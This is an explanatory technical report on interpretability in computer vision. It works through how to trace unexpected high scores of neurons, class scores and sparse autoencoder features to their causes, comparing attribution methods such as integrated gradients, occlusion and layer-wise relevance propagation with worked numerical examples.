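# Tracing unexpected high scores in learned image features to their causes in the image

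## What a high score can and cannot tell us

A computer vision system that sorts photographs into categories computes a number for each category and reports the category with the highest number. It also computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and what these measure is learned in training rather than chosen in advance by people. To understand such a system or explain a particular mistake, researchers often start with an unexpectedly high number and trace it back to whatever in the image raised it.

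This report studies units. A unit is any function f that takes an image x and returns a single number f(x), its score, which much of the literature calls an activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, "any scalar function of network inputs". A unit can be a single neuron, a class score (such as the system's number for "vase"), or an anomaly score, which measures how far an image departs from a set of normal images. It can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the first network's internal numbers. A test that needs only images and scores works on all of these.

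Suppose a unit in a photo classifier scores high on pictures of vases, so its users call it the vase unit. It then gives a very high score to a photograph of cut flowers lying on an indoor dining table, with no vase. Several properties of the photograph could be responsible, where a property is anything about an image that one can name and check, such as an object, colour, texture or background. Vases in photographs tend to hold flowers and stand on indoor tables, so a unit that responds only to flowers, or only to tables, would have looked like a vase unit on nearly every picture its users tried. Flowers and tables are therefore confounds for the vase, because they tend to occur with it and either could account for the score.

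That photograph is invented, but in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a vase classifier that relies on flowers and tested whether their method would find the dependence. They also ran the method on two widely used, unaltered models. The results suggested that the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

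Calling something a vase unit explains it by claiming that it scores high when, and only when, a vase is present. Either half of that claim can be false while the other is true. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) makes the claim precise by treating the property as a function too. In this formulation, c(x) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that image x contains the property, and the explanation is good to the extent that f and c agree. Explanations of real units hold only to a degree. One high-scoring flower picture shows that "only when" is not strictly true, which is a reason to try the rival explanations but not enough to reject the vase explanation.

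### How a network arrives at a score

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image's pixel values. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and usually sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, with large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. The next layer runs its own filters over all these maps together, so its values depend on larger areas of the image and on more complicated patterns. Researchers usually take a channel's mean or maximum to get a single score. To compute a class score, the network typically averages each of the final maps and takes a weighted sum of the averages, with separate weights for each class.

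The mean and maximum can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose that, on a map of 49 positions, one image gives 10 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, for a maximum of 10 and a mean of about 0.2. Another gives 1 everywhere, so its maximum and mean are both 1. The first image ranks higher by maximum, but the second ranks higher by mean. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same effect when choosing example images for a channel, where the maximum favours images in which a small area matches strongly.

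A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead; with patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, adds information about the patch's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their account of transformers, one layer computes

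h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

For each patch, the attention step computes weights over all the patches and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the patch's vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each vector separately. A unit can be one neuron inside an MLP or a direction w in the space of vectors, in which case its score for a vector h is the product w·h. Many vision transformers also carry one extra vector that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image, and they compute the class scores from it. Because attention moves information between patches, the vector at a table leg may hold information about the flowers after a few layers, so a high score at one patch need not come from that patch.

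An anomaly score depends on a comparison as well as on a network's features. PatchCore, a method for finding defects in manufactured goods, passes defect-free images through a convolutional network and stores the resulting patch vectors in a memory bank. For a new image, it measures how far each patch vector lies from the bank and returns the largest distance, so one patch can set the score of the whole image. The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compares 784 patches per image and averages each patch's distance over the nine nearest entries, which reduces the effect of any one odd entry. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes a version that uses only the nearest entry and then corrects for how typical that entry is.

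### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons cannot be described by a single word. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that scores high for apples, sports and net-like patterns, and *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports one that responds to both donuts and carrots. Researchers call such units polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the possibility of polysemantic neurons to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

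Whether two properties count as unrelated depends partly on how we describe them. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* classifies a neuron for airplanes and airports as having a single meaning, but concedes that the neuron could also be described as representing two properties, or one called aviation. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its score also changes the model's behaviour in connection with both properties. A collection of top-scoring pictures could rarely show that a neuron meets this test.

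A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than its vectors have dimensions. It does this by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, so each neuron responds slightly to many properties. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

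Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the separate directions. The researcher collects vectors e from one place in the trained network, for instance one vector per patch, and trains two small functions on them. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, slightly simplified, these are

z = σ(W(e − b) + c) and ê = Dz + b.

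The encoder turns e into a much longer list z, and the function σ sets most of the entries in z to zero or close to it. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation ê of the original vector by multiplying each column of the matrix D by its entry in z and adding up the results. A standard training objective is to minimise ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is there so the autoencoder learns to describe each patch with few entries. Each entry of z is an SAE feature, and therefore a unit, and its largest value over the patches is its score for the image. The penalty also shrinks entries that should be large, so a feature can score low on an image that plainly contains its property. Some variants avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries instead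 of using the penalty.

Studies disagree about how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work for images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAEs give valid and interpretable features in vision models, and used them to steer an image generator. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) measured how consistently each feature keeps to a single meaning in models that handle both text and images, and in one layer got 0.869 for text but only 0.492 for images. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, and all reconstructed their input well, with R² (the share of variation recovered) between 0.89 and 0.99. But when a language model described selected features in words and used the descriptions to predict patch scores, the average correlation with the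 true scores never reached 0.5. Some of that shortfall may come from the test, which replaced the image patches with captions and so lost visual detail. Even so, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a feature stands for one nameable property, and an SAE feature labelled "vase" needs the same checks as a neuron with that label.

### When a score counts as a spike

A spike is a score far above what the unit gives on a stated reference set of images. In practice, researchers choose a small fraction, find the threshold t that this fraction of the reference scores exceeds, and count f(x) as high if it exceeds t. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations as the common choice. Some reference scores always exceed a threshold chosen this way, even if the unit's scores barely vary.

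Whether a picture counts as a spike can depend on the reference set. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. Dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20k images and 12.0% of Pascal images. If a unit scored every dog picture above every other picture, then with a 0.5% cut-off, practically any dog picture would count as a spike against ADE20k, but only the highest-scoring 1 in 24 would against Pascal.

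Explanations also depend on the reference set. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a standard method to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually fell below the method's own cut-off on the other, which suggests that polysemantic neurons were not the main cause of the differences.

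An explanation that covers only scores above a high threshold can be correct and still leave out most of what a channel does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, one at a time and measured the change in its accuracy and loss. On average, the top-scoring 0.2% of images accounted for only about 1.5% of a channel's total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. In one channel, snow and skiing produced the highest scores, and dog-like animals produced lower ones.

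When a score triggers an action, someone has to set the threshold beforehand. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets it for eye scans using normal scans and scans with artificial disturbances, but no examples of real disease. A scan that scores above the threshold differs from the normal scans, but the cause might be disease or something else, such as a scanner fault.

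### Three questions about one spike

People who ask why the vase unit scored high on the flower picture may want to know, among other things, which pixels produced the score. The answer might be the area around the petals, and it applies only to that image. It doesn't show which property of those pixels mattered, since the same area contains flowers, the colour red and a particular texture.

Or they may want to know which property the unit responds to in general. Answering this takes many images, including some without flowers and some with vases but no flowers. Yan and colleagues give a medical case where a wrong answer would do harm. A model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and its users believe that one of its neurons represents lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings particular to one hospital.

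A unit may respond to a property because the property is associated with the label that the system was meant to predict. Flowers probably are associated with the label "vase" in ordinary photographs, so a unit could come to depend on them even though they are not vases. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may also use an input that has no statistical association with the label, because the input helps it cancel noise in another one. The paper calls this a suppressor variable and suggests lighting as an example in images. Knowing that a model uses lighting therefore does not show that lighting is associated with the label.

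### Where a spike can come from

For the flower picture, at least five kinds of cause are possible.

- The intended property is there after all, and the person who checked the image missed a small vase on a shelf in the background.
- A confound raised the score, either the flowers or the indoor table.
- A combination did it. The unit may need flowers and a table together and stay low for each alone. La Rosa and Gilpin search for explanations of this form, such as "(Cat OR Car) AND White".
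- The unit is polysemantic, and the picture contains some quite different thing that it also responds to, say a lampshade.
- The network's own processing produced the high number. Some vision transformers build up very large values at patches of plain background, where there is little to see.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and no single kind of evidence separates them all. Attribution methods, which divide a score among the pixels or patches of an image, can point to the petals or the shelf, but mathematical results limit what we can conclude from such a division. A unit's highest-scoring images suggest properties to test, although viewers may settle on the wrong one. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) adds that an SAE feature's top-scoring patches may mislead when the cause of its activation is elsewhere in the image.

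Researchers can use labelled images to measure how well each rival explanation fits the scores, provided that the collection contains vases without flowers and flowers without vases. If it doesn't, they can edit the flowers out of a picture, or generate a picture of an empty vase, and see whether the score changes. Automated systems can run many such experiments in sequence, and researchers can check these systems on models with a planted dependence, where the right answer is known. To decide which explanations to test first, researchers can look at confounds already found in trained models. Many of these are described as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. For spikes that come from the network's own processing, the useful evidence is in the layers where the large values arise.

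## Tracing one score to parts of one image

Attribution methods give each pixel or patch a number for how much it contributed to one score, and researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap over the image. For the photograph of cut flowers on a dining table, a good heatmap would be bright over whatever made the vase unit score so high. Different methods often give different results for the same image and unit, largely because they measure different things. Some measure how the score would change if part of the image changed, and others divide the score among the pixels or patches so that their shares add up to the total.

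### Small changes and removals

The gradient of a score f lists the rate at which the score changes with each input. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, then ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Standard software computes these rates in a single backward pass through the network. Many researchers then multiply each rate by the pixel's value, a method called Input×Gradient. In a linear model, where f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, this product is exactly what each input adds to the score.

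Deep networks are not linear, and a gradient describes only tiny changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the method attributes none of the score to x, even though x is the only input. Similarly, if the vase unit's score has levelled off for the flower picture, making the petals slightly redder doesn't change the score, and the heatmap is dark over the petals.

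Occlusion is more direct: the researcher removes one part of the image and computes the score again. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, call this leave-one-out and define it as

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i).

Occlusion needs 197 runs of the network for an image of 196 patches, and more than 50,000 to treat each pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately. It uses only the scores, so it works even without access to the network's internals.

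The score without a patch is hard to measure because a photograph has no empty value. The researcher has to paint something over the patch, such as black, grey or a blur, and the paint can affect the score too. The size of the removed part also matters. If the flowers cover thirty patches, removing any one patch may hardly change the score, although removing all thirty would.

### Integrated gradients

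Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients so that a score that has levelled off would no longer hide its causes. The method compares the image x with a baseline x′, a reference input that is often a black image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline. The integral averages pixel i's gradient over the fade, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In Sundararajan and colleagues' one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so x now receives the whole score. They found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral in practice.

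The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Users can check their computed sum against this difference, and if it is clearly off, they need more steps.

The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and carries no signal, and for object recognition they suggest a black image. The second condition is needed because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions computed against that photograph would partly reflect the microscope. A drawback of a black baseline is that wherever the photograph itself is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and so is the attribution, whatever the unit responds to. For example, a perfectly black vase would always be dark in the heatmap.

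A black baseline is also an awkward choice for explaining a spike. Suppose the vase unit gives 0 for a black image, 4 for a typical photograph and 10 for the flower picture. The attributions add up to 10, but only 6 of those points are unusual. Part of the heatmap therefore accounts for the 4 points that almost any photograph would get.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed starting from the score and working back through the network one layer at a time. The output neuron begins with a relevance equal to f(x). Each neuron then passes its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its connection to neuron k has weight wᵢₖ, it contributed aᵢwᵢₖ, and it receives

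Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 12 had contributions of 4, 3 and −1 from its three inputs. The contributions sum to 6, so the neuron passes back 8, 6 and −2, which sum to 12. The input with the negative share lowered the neuron's sum. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from all of them. The process continues down to the pixels, and the total relevance at every layer equals f(x), a property called conservation.

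Conservation does not determine how to divide the relevance. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is therefore a family of rules. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value close to zero. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes the heatmap less noisy but also emphasises evidence for the score. A neuron's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs, also receives a share of relevance, which researchers either leave with the bias or spread over the inputs.

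Attention needs rules of its own. The weighted mixture that an attention step adds to patch j is

Oⱼ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the content offered by patch i and Aⱼᵢ is the weight that patch j puts on it. The network computes these weights from the image too, by comparing two further vectors for each patch, a query and a key, and applying the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. The basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights, so it does not apply directly.

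*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two ways around this. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP) treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance to the contents V. If the patch at the table leg took its content from the petals, the relevance goes to the petals, but the method does not trace why that patch's attention went to them. AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also traces relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product AⱼᵢVᵢ equally between its two factors, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so it can give relevance to patches that only influenced where the attention went.

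Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. They replaced patches with a neutral value, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of falling confidence. A larger area means the ranking better separates important patches from unimportant ones. AttnLRP scored 6.19, integrated gradients 1.54 and Input×Gradient 0.80. KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's average effect from many runs with different groups of patches removed, scored 4.71. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule its inventors had proposed, but 6.06 with the γ-rule that AttnLRP also used. On this model, the choice of rule for the ordinary layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

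Other comparisons favour CP-LRP. You and colleagues compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT, a language model, using two sets of film reviews. On single sentences, CP-LRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52 and AttnLRP at 0.22. On full-length reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero on both sets. These results are for text, and the figures may differ for images.

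The same work shows that the equal split can give different relevances for two networks that compute the same function. For f = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the score is 24. A network that multiplies x₁ by x₂ first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies x₂ by x₃ first gives 12, 6 and 6. Removing any one input lowers the score by 24 in both networks. You and colleagues built two such equivalent networks for recognising handwritten digits, and their AttnLRP heatmaps correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps for both networks, since it depends only on the function, but those heatmaps had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

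Relevance can also be lost during the backward pass. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original score was left at the end, and got 0.29 with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 0.82 with CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues treat the softmax as having a built-in constant, because it gives every patch some weight even when all its inputs are zero. This constant absorbs relevance as any bias does, so they would not call the missing part an error. *Revisiting LRP* finds that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also lost relevance by ignoring the information about each patch's position. An AttnLRP heatmap may therefore rank patches well without its numbers adding up to the score.

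### A unit that needs two things at once

The flower picture might have scored high because the unit needs flowers and an indoor table together. A minimal version of such a unit is

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where x₁ is 1 if there are flowers and 0 if not, and x₂ does the same for the table. The score is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. For the picture (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the methods give the following results.

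- Gradient: at (1, 1) the sum inside the brackets is 1, which is above zero, so the score rises one for one with each input. The gradient is (1, 1), and multiplying by the inputs leaves it unchanged.
- Occlusion: without flowers the score is f(0, 1) = 0, so flowers get 1 − 0 = 1. The table also gets 1. Together they make 2, twice the score.
- Integrated gradients: along the fade both inputs equal α, and the score is max(0, 2α − 1). Both gradients are 0 until α reaches one half, and 1 from then on. Each input gets 0.5, and together they make 1.
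- LRP: the contributions are 1 from flowers, 1 from the table and −1 from the constant. The ε-rule gives each input 1 and the constant −1. If the researcher spreads the constant's share equally over the inputs, each ends up with 0.5.

All of these numbers are correct by their own definitions, but they are easy to misread. Someone who sees 0.5 and 0.5 may think that flowers alone would have produced half the score, when they would have produced none of it. Integrated gradients reveals little about how inputs combine, as we can see by comparing this unit with one that averages its inputs and another that scores 1 if at least one input is present.

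| Unit | Score with both | Score with one | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Averages: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Needs either: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same result for all three units. Occlusion distinguishes them here, but it gives zero for both inputs to the unit that needs either one, which could suggest that neither matters. To check this, the researcher also has to remove both inputs together, which lowers the score by 1 in every row. When the drops from separate removals add up to more than the joint drop, as they do for the unit that needs both inputs, each input's effect depends on the other being present. A smaller total means that one input can stand in for the other.

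This test takes little work if somebody has already thought of the two properties to check. Searching without candidates is harder, because 196 patches form 19,110 pairs and a property rarely fits into one patch. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. Some methods divide relevance among pairs of inputs, but researchers developed them for scores that measure how similar two things are.

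Integrated gradients can assign zero to an input that the unit needs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. The smaller input, x₁, determines the score at every point of the fade, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Yet setting x₂ to zero would reduce the score to 0. The Shapley method, which averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". In the flower picture, a large and prominent table could stay dark for this reason. Bright regions can also mislead, because a suppressor variable, which has no association with the label, can receive a share of the score.

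### The patch with the high score may not be the cause

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak test the habit of looking for an SAE feature's meaning in the patch where it scores highest. They trained an SAE at each layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, using 500 million patches from the ImageNet photographs. They then used AttnLRP to trace a feature's score at one patch back through the SAE's encoder and the layers below it to the patches of the original image. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

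For many features, the attribution map points to the same patch that scores highest. An exception is a feature that Han and colleagues labelled "Despair". In one photograph, it scores highest at a patch of bare floor in the background, while the attribution map points to spilled pills. They report that the feature scores high only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together, which the floor patch alone would not reveal. Attention can carry this information to the floor patch, although some transformers also build up very large values at background patches for unrelated reasons.

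If the description is right, "Despair" is a real case of a unit that needs two things at once, and the cautions about the two-input example apply to its map. The evidence consists of example images. A direct test would compare scores for the same photograph with only the pills removed, only the face removed, and both removed. A second feature, for roaring faces, apparently needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

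To see how common such cases are, Han and colleagues examined the first 100 features at each layer by hand. They counted a feature as non-local if its top-scoring patches were outside the areas the attribution map highlighted. Before layer 9 they found few, and all of these scored high only on the extra vector that belongs to no patch. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% were non-local. Many of these represented abstract or composite things, such as "knight in armour" and "three".

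The 14% is a rough figure. Even if the 100 features had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, and these were the first 100, not a random sample. Han and colleagues used Matryoshka SAEs, in which the earliest features must be able to reconstruct the vectors without the rest, so the first 100 are probably more general than most. They also concede that judging locality by eye is subjective. Even so, the high-scoring patch seems to be a fair guide for most features, though the scores alone don't show which features are the exceptions.

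### Inserting patches into a blank image

An attribution map may not show what actually drives the score, so Han and colleagues checked their maps with an insertion test. They began with a blank image, added patches from the original photograph in order of importance, and recorded the feature's score as the image filled up. They summarized each test by the area under the curve of these scores, which is larger when the score recovers early.

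Suppose an image has ten patches and a feature needs two of them. If a ranking places these two first, the score reaches its full value after two insertions and is full for nine of the ten steps. If it places them sixth and ninth, the score reaches its full value only after nine insertions and is full for two steps. The shape of the curve also shows how the score changes with each insertion, which the area under the curve does not. For a feature like "Despair", inserting the pills alone should do almost nothing, and the score should jump when the face follows.

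Han and colleagues compared ranking patches by attribution with ranking them by the feature's own patch scores. Attribution restored the score much faster across the layers, and gave a modest improvement even for local features. Among the attribution methods, AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients, which agrees with what Achtibat and colleagues found for class scores. The result is fairly strong evidence against KernelSHAP, which might be expected to do well on this test because it computes its values from images with missing patches.

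The design's weak point is the blank image, because a few patches on an empty background look unlike anything in the training data, and their hard edges are themselves visual features. Both the network and the SAE may behave differently on such images than on photographs. Sundararajan et al. raised this objection to tests that alter pixels, and Achtibat et al. and You et al. accept that it applies to their own experiments. The blank background also removes anything in the real scene that would have lowered the score. A successful insertion therefore shows that certain patches are enough to raise the score on a blank background, but not that the feature depends on them in ordinary photographs, where something else might raise it instead.

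Starting from the full photograph and deleting patches avoids some of this, since the first few images are still close to natural. But for class scores, Nishankar and colleagues found that many modern vision transformers are so robust to missing regions that masking an important one barely changes the prediction. On the ten architectures they studied, a common measure of the correlation between attributions and the effect of masking was indistinguishable from noise for every attribution method. Individual SAE features may or may not be as robust as class scores, so it is worth checking before relying on a deletion test.

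Another common check is whether the brightest pixel falls on the labelled object. This check is weak because the object is large and central in many photographs. Nishankar and colleagues showed that a fixed bright spot in the middle, computed without using the image, passes almost every time. Maps can also pass when the calculation behind them has failed. On some architectures, the total relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network, yet the brightest pixel was still on the object.

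When a classifier relies on a confound, this check can give the wrong heatmap a better score. If a vase classifier relies on flowers, a correct heatmap should be bright on the flowers, so it would score poorly if the check measures brightness on the vase. Sundararajan and colleagues found a mild case in their own results, where a network's attributions for a cabbage butterfly included the leaf the butterfly was sitting on.

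Nishankar and colleagues tested 14 earlier methods, and each failed on at least one family of architectures. Grad-CAM, a popular method that weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, was nearly perfect on convolutional networks. But on EfficientViT, a transformer with a different form of attention, it located objects less accurately than a randomly placed point. The team's own method, HiLRP, breaks each network into four basic kinds of operation and applies a relevance rule to each. It can start from any number the network computes, not just class scores.

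### Comparing an unexpected image with a typical one

Neuroscientists have a version of the vase problem. Some areas of the monkey brain contain neurons that respond more strongly to pictures of bodies than of objects, but certain objects also excite them strongly. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain these exceptions by pairing each such object with a picture of a body that resembles it in the features that the neurons respond to.

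They recorded from two body-selective areas in each of two macaques. Each recording site picked up several neighbouring neurons, and its firing rate plays the part of the score. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so the team first built a model of each site. They passed each image through most of a trained convolutional network, ResNet-50, took the vector a of feature values at one learned location, and predicted the response as

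ŷ = ⟨a, w⟩ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + ….

For each site, the team fitted the weights w and the location to responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in many poses, seen from 16 angles on a grey background. The training data included no responses to objects. If the model could still predict which objects would excite a site, some of the same visual features must drive the site's responses to both bodies and objects.

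The team next ran the models on 6,857 pictures of objects. For each site, they picked the objects with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and the object most similar to the body picture that the site responded to most strongly. They then showed these objects to the monkeys. Predicted and recorded responses correlated positively and significantly at 93.7% of sites in one area and 95.3% in the other. Picking objects from both extremes makes a correlation easier to detect, and a significant correlation can be weak. The result still supports the idea that the neurons respond, at least in part, to visual features that some objects share with bodies.

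To find the right body picture for a given object, Lappe and colleagues needed a measure of similarity specific to each site. They used

s(x₁, x₂) = ⟨a₁⊙w, a₂⊙w⟩ / (‖a₁⊙w‖ ‖a₂⊙w‖),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors after each feature has been scaled by its weight. Take three features with weights (2, 1, 0), an object with values (3, 0, 5) and a body with values (2, 4, 0). The plain cosine is only 0.23, because the object's large third value has no counterpart in the body. That feature has no weight at this site, however, and with the weights included the similarity is 0.71. The body picture with the highest similarity becomes the reference image. For the published examples, the team chose the most similar pair from a site's five most exciting objects and fifteen most exciting bodies.

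The last step highlights what the two pictures share. An ordinary gradient map for the model adds up one map per feature, using the weights wᵢ. Lappe and colleagues replaced these with

βᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ for the object) × (aᵢwᵢ for the body) / (‖a₁⊙w‖ ‖a₂⊙w‖),

which is large only if the feature is active in both pictures and also matters at this site. In the three-feature example, only the first feature gets any weight. The team smoothed each feature's gradient map and scaled it to the same length before adding them up, and produced one heatmap for the object and one for the body. Because the β values add up to s, a poorly matched pair can only produce faint heatmaps. One side effect is that wᵢ enters twice, so a shared feature that lowers the predicted response counts as much as one that raises it.

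In the pairs, long, extended parts of objects often matched arms and shoulders, while other objects matched tails, heads or torsos. Some compact objects matched a crouching monkey with no protruding limbs, even though earlier work had described body neurons as preferring spiky shapes. The heatmap for the same object could be bright in different places for different sites. A few objects excited a site strongly but shared nothing visible with the bodies that excited it most, and their heatmaps were faint, as expected. The neurons may have been responding to something absent from the body pictures, or the model may have missed part of what drives them.

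A single heatmap doesn't show which property of a bright region mattered, but a reference image can help narrow it down. If the handle of an object is bright and the matching region is the arm of a grey monkey, properties that the arm lacks become less likely, and a long thin shape becomes a good candidate. The two regions may still share several properties, and the viewer has to choose among them. The choice of reference images also limits which matches are possible, and here all the bodies in them were of the same computer-generated animal.

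The same method is easier to apply to artificial units, because a direction in a network's vector space already comes with its weights. For the flower picture, one would look for the closest match among the vase unit's high-scoring vase pictures. If both heatmaps were bright on petals, that would suggest that flowers had been raising the score in the vase pictures too. Confirming this would require changing the pictures. The monkey study also lacks this kind of confirmation, and Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the animals only the highlighted fragments and recording whether the neurons still respond.

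## What theory says attribution cannot establish

A heatmap explains a model's score, but people often read it as evidence about the world too. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that popular attribution methods do not support this reading, because they regularly give importance to inputs that have no association with the label. By this argument, if a classifier of brain scans gives a high score for a disease and the heatmap is bright over one region, that does not show that the region has something to do with the disease. Their argument concerns the link between a property and the label, while other theoretical results concern which pixels produced a score and what a unit responds to in general.

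### An uninformative input that gets most of the credit

Haufe and colleagues start from a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every input xⱼ to which it gives a clearly non-zero importance is statistically associated with the target y, the quantity that the model learned to predict:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent.

A method can meet this requirement and still overlook inputs that matter, and the association it requires need not be causal. Even so, common methods violate the requirement on two very small problems.

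Example A has two equally likely classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two inputs:

x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ have mean 0, variances 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, it gives no information about the class by itself. For example, the data could be photographs of vases that are either white (y = 1) or dark (y = −1). Then x₁ is the brightness of the vase and x₂ is the brightness of the wall behind it, both relative to their averages. The noise is mostly the lighting in the room, which affects both readings.

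Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear model for this problem, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise terms and c is their correlation. Here cs₁/s₂ = 0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) ≈ 1.01, so the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative input has the slightly larger weight.

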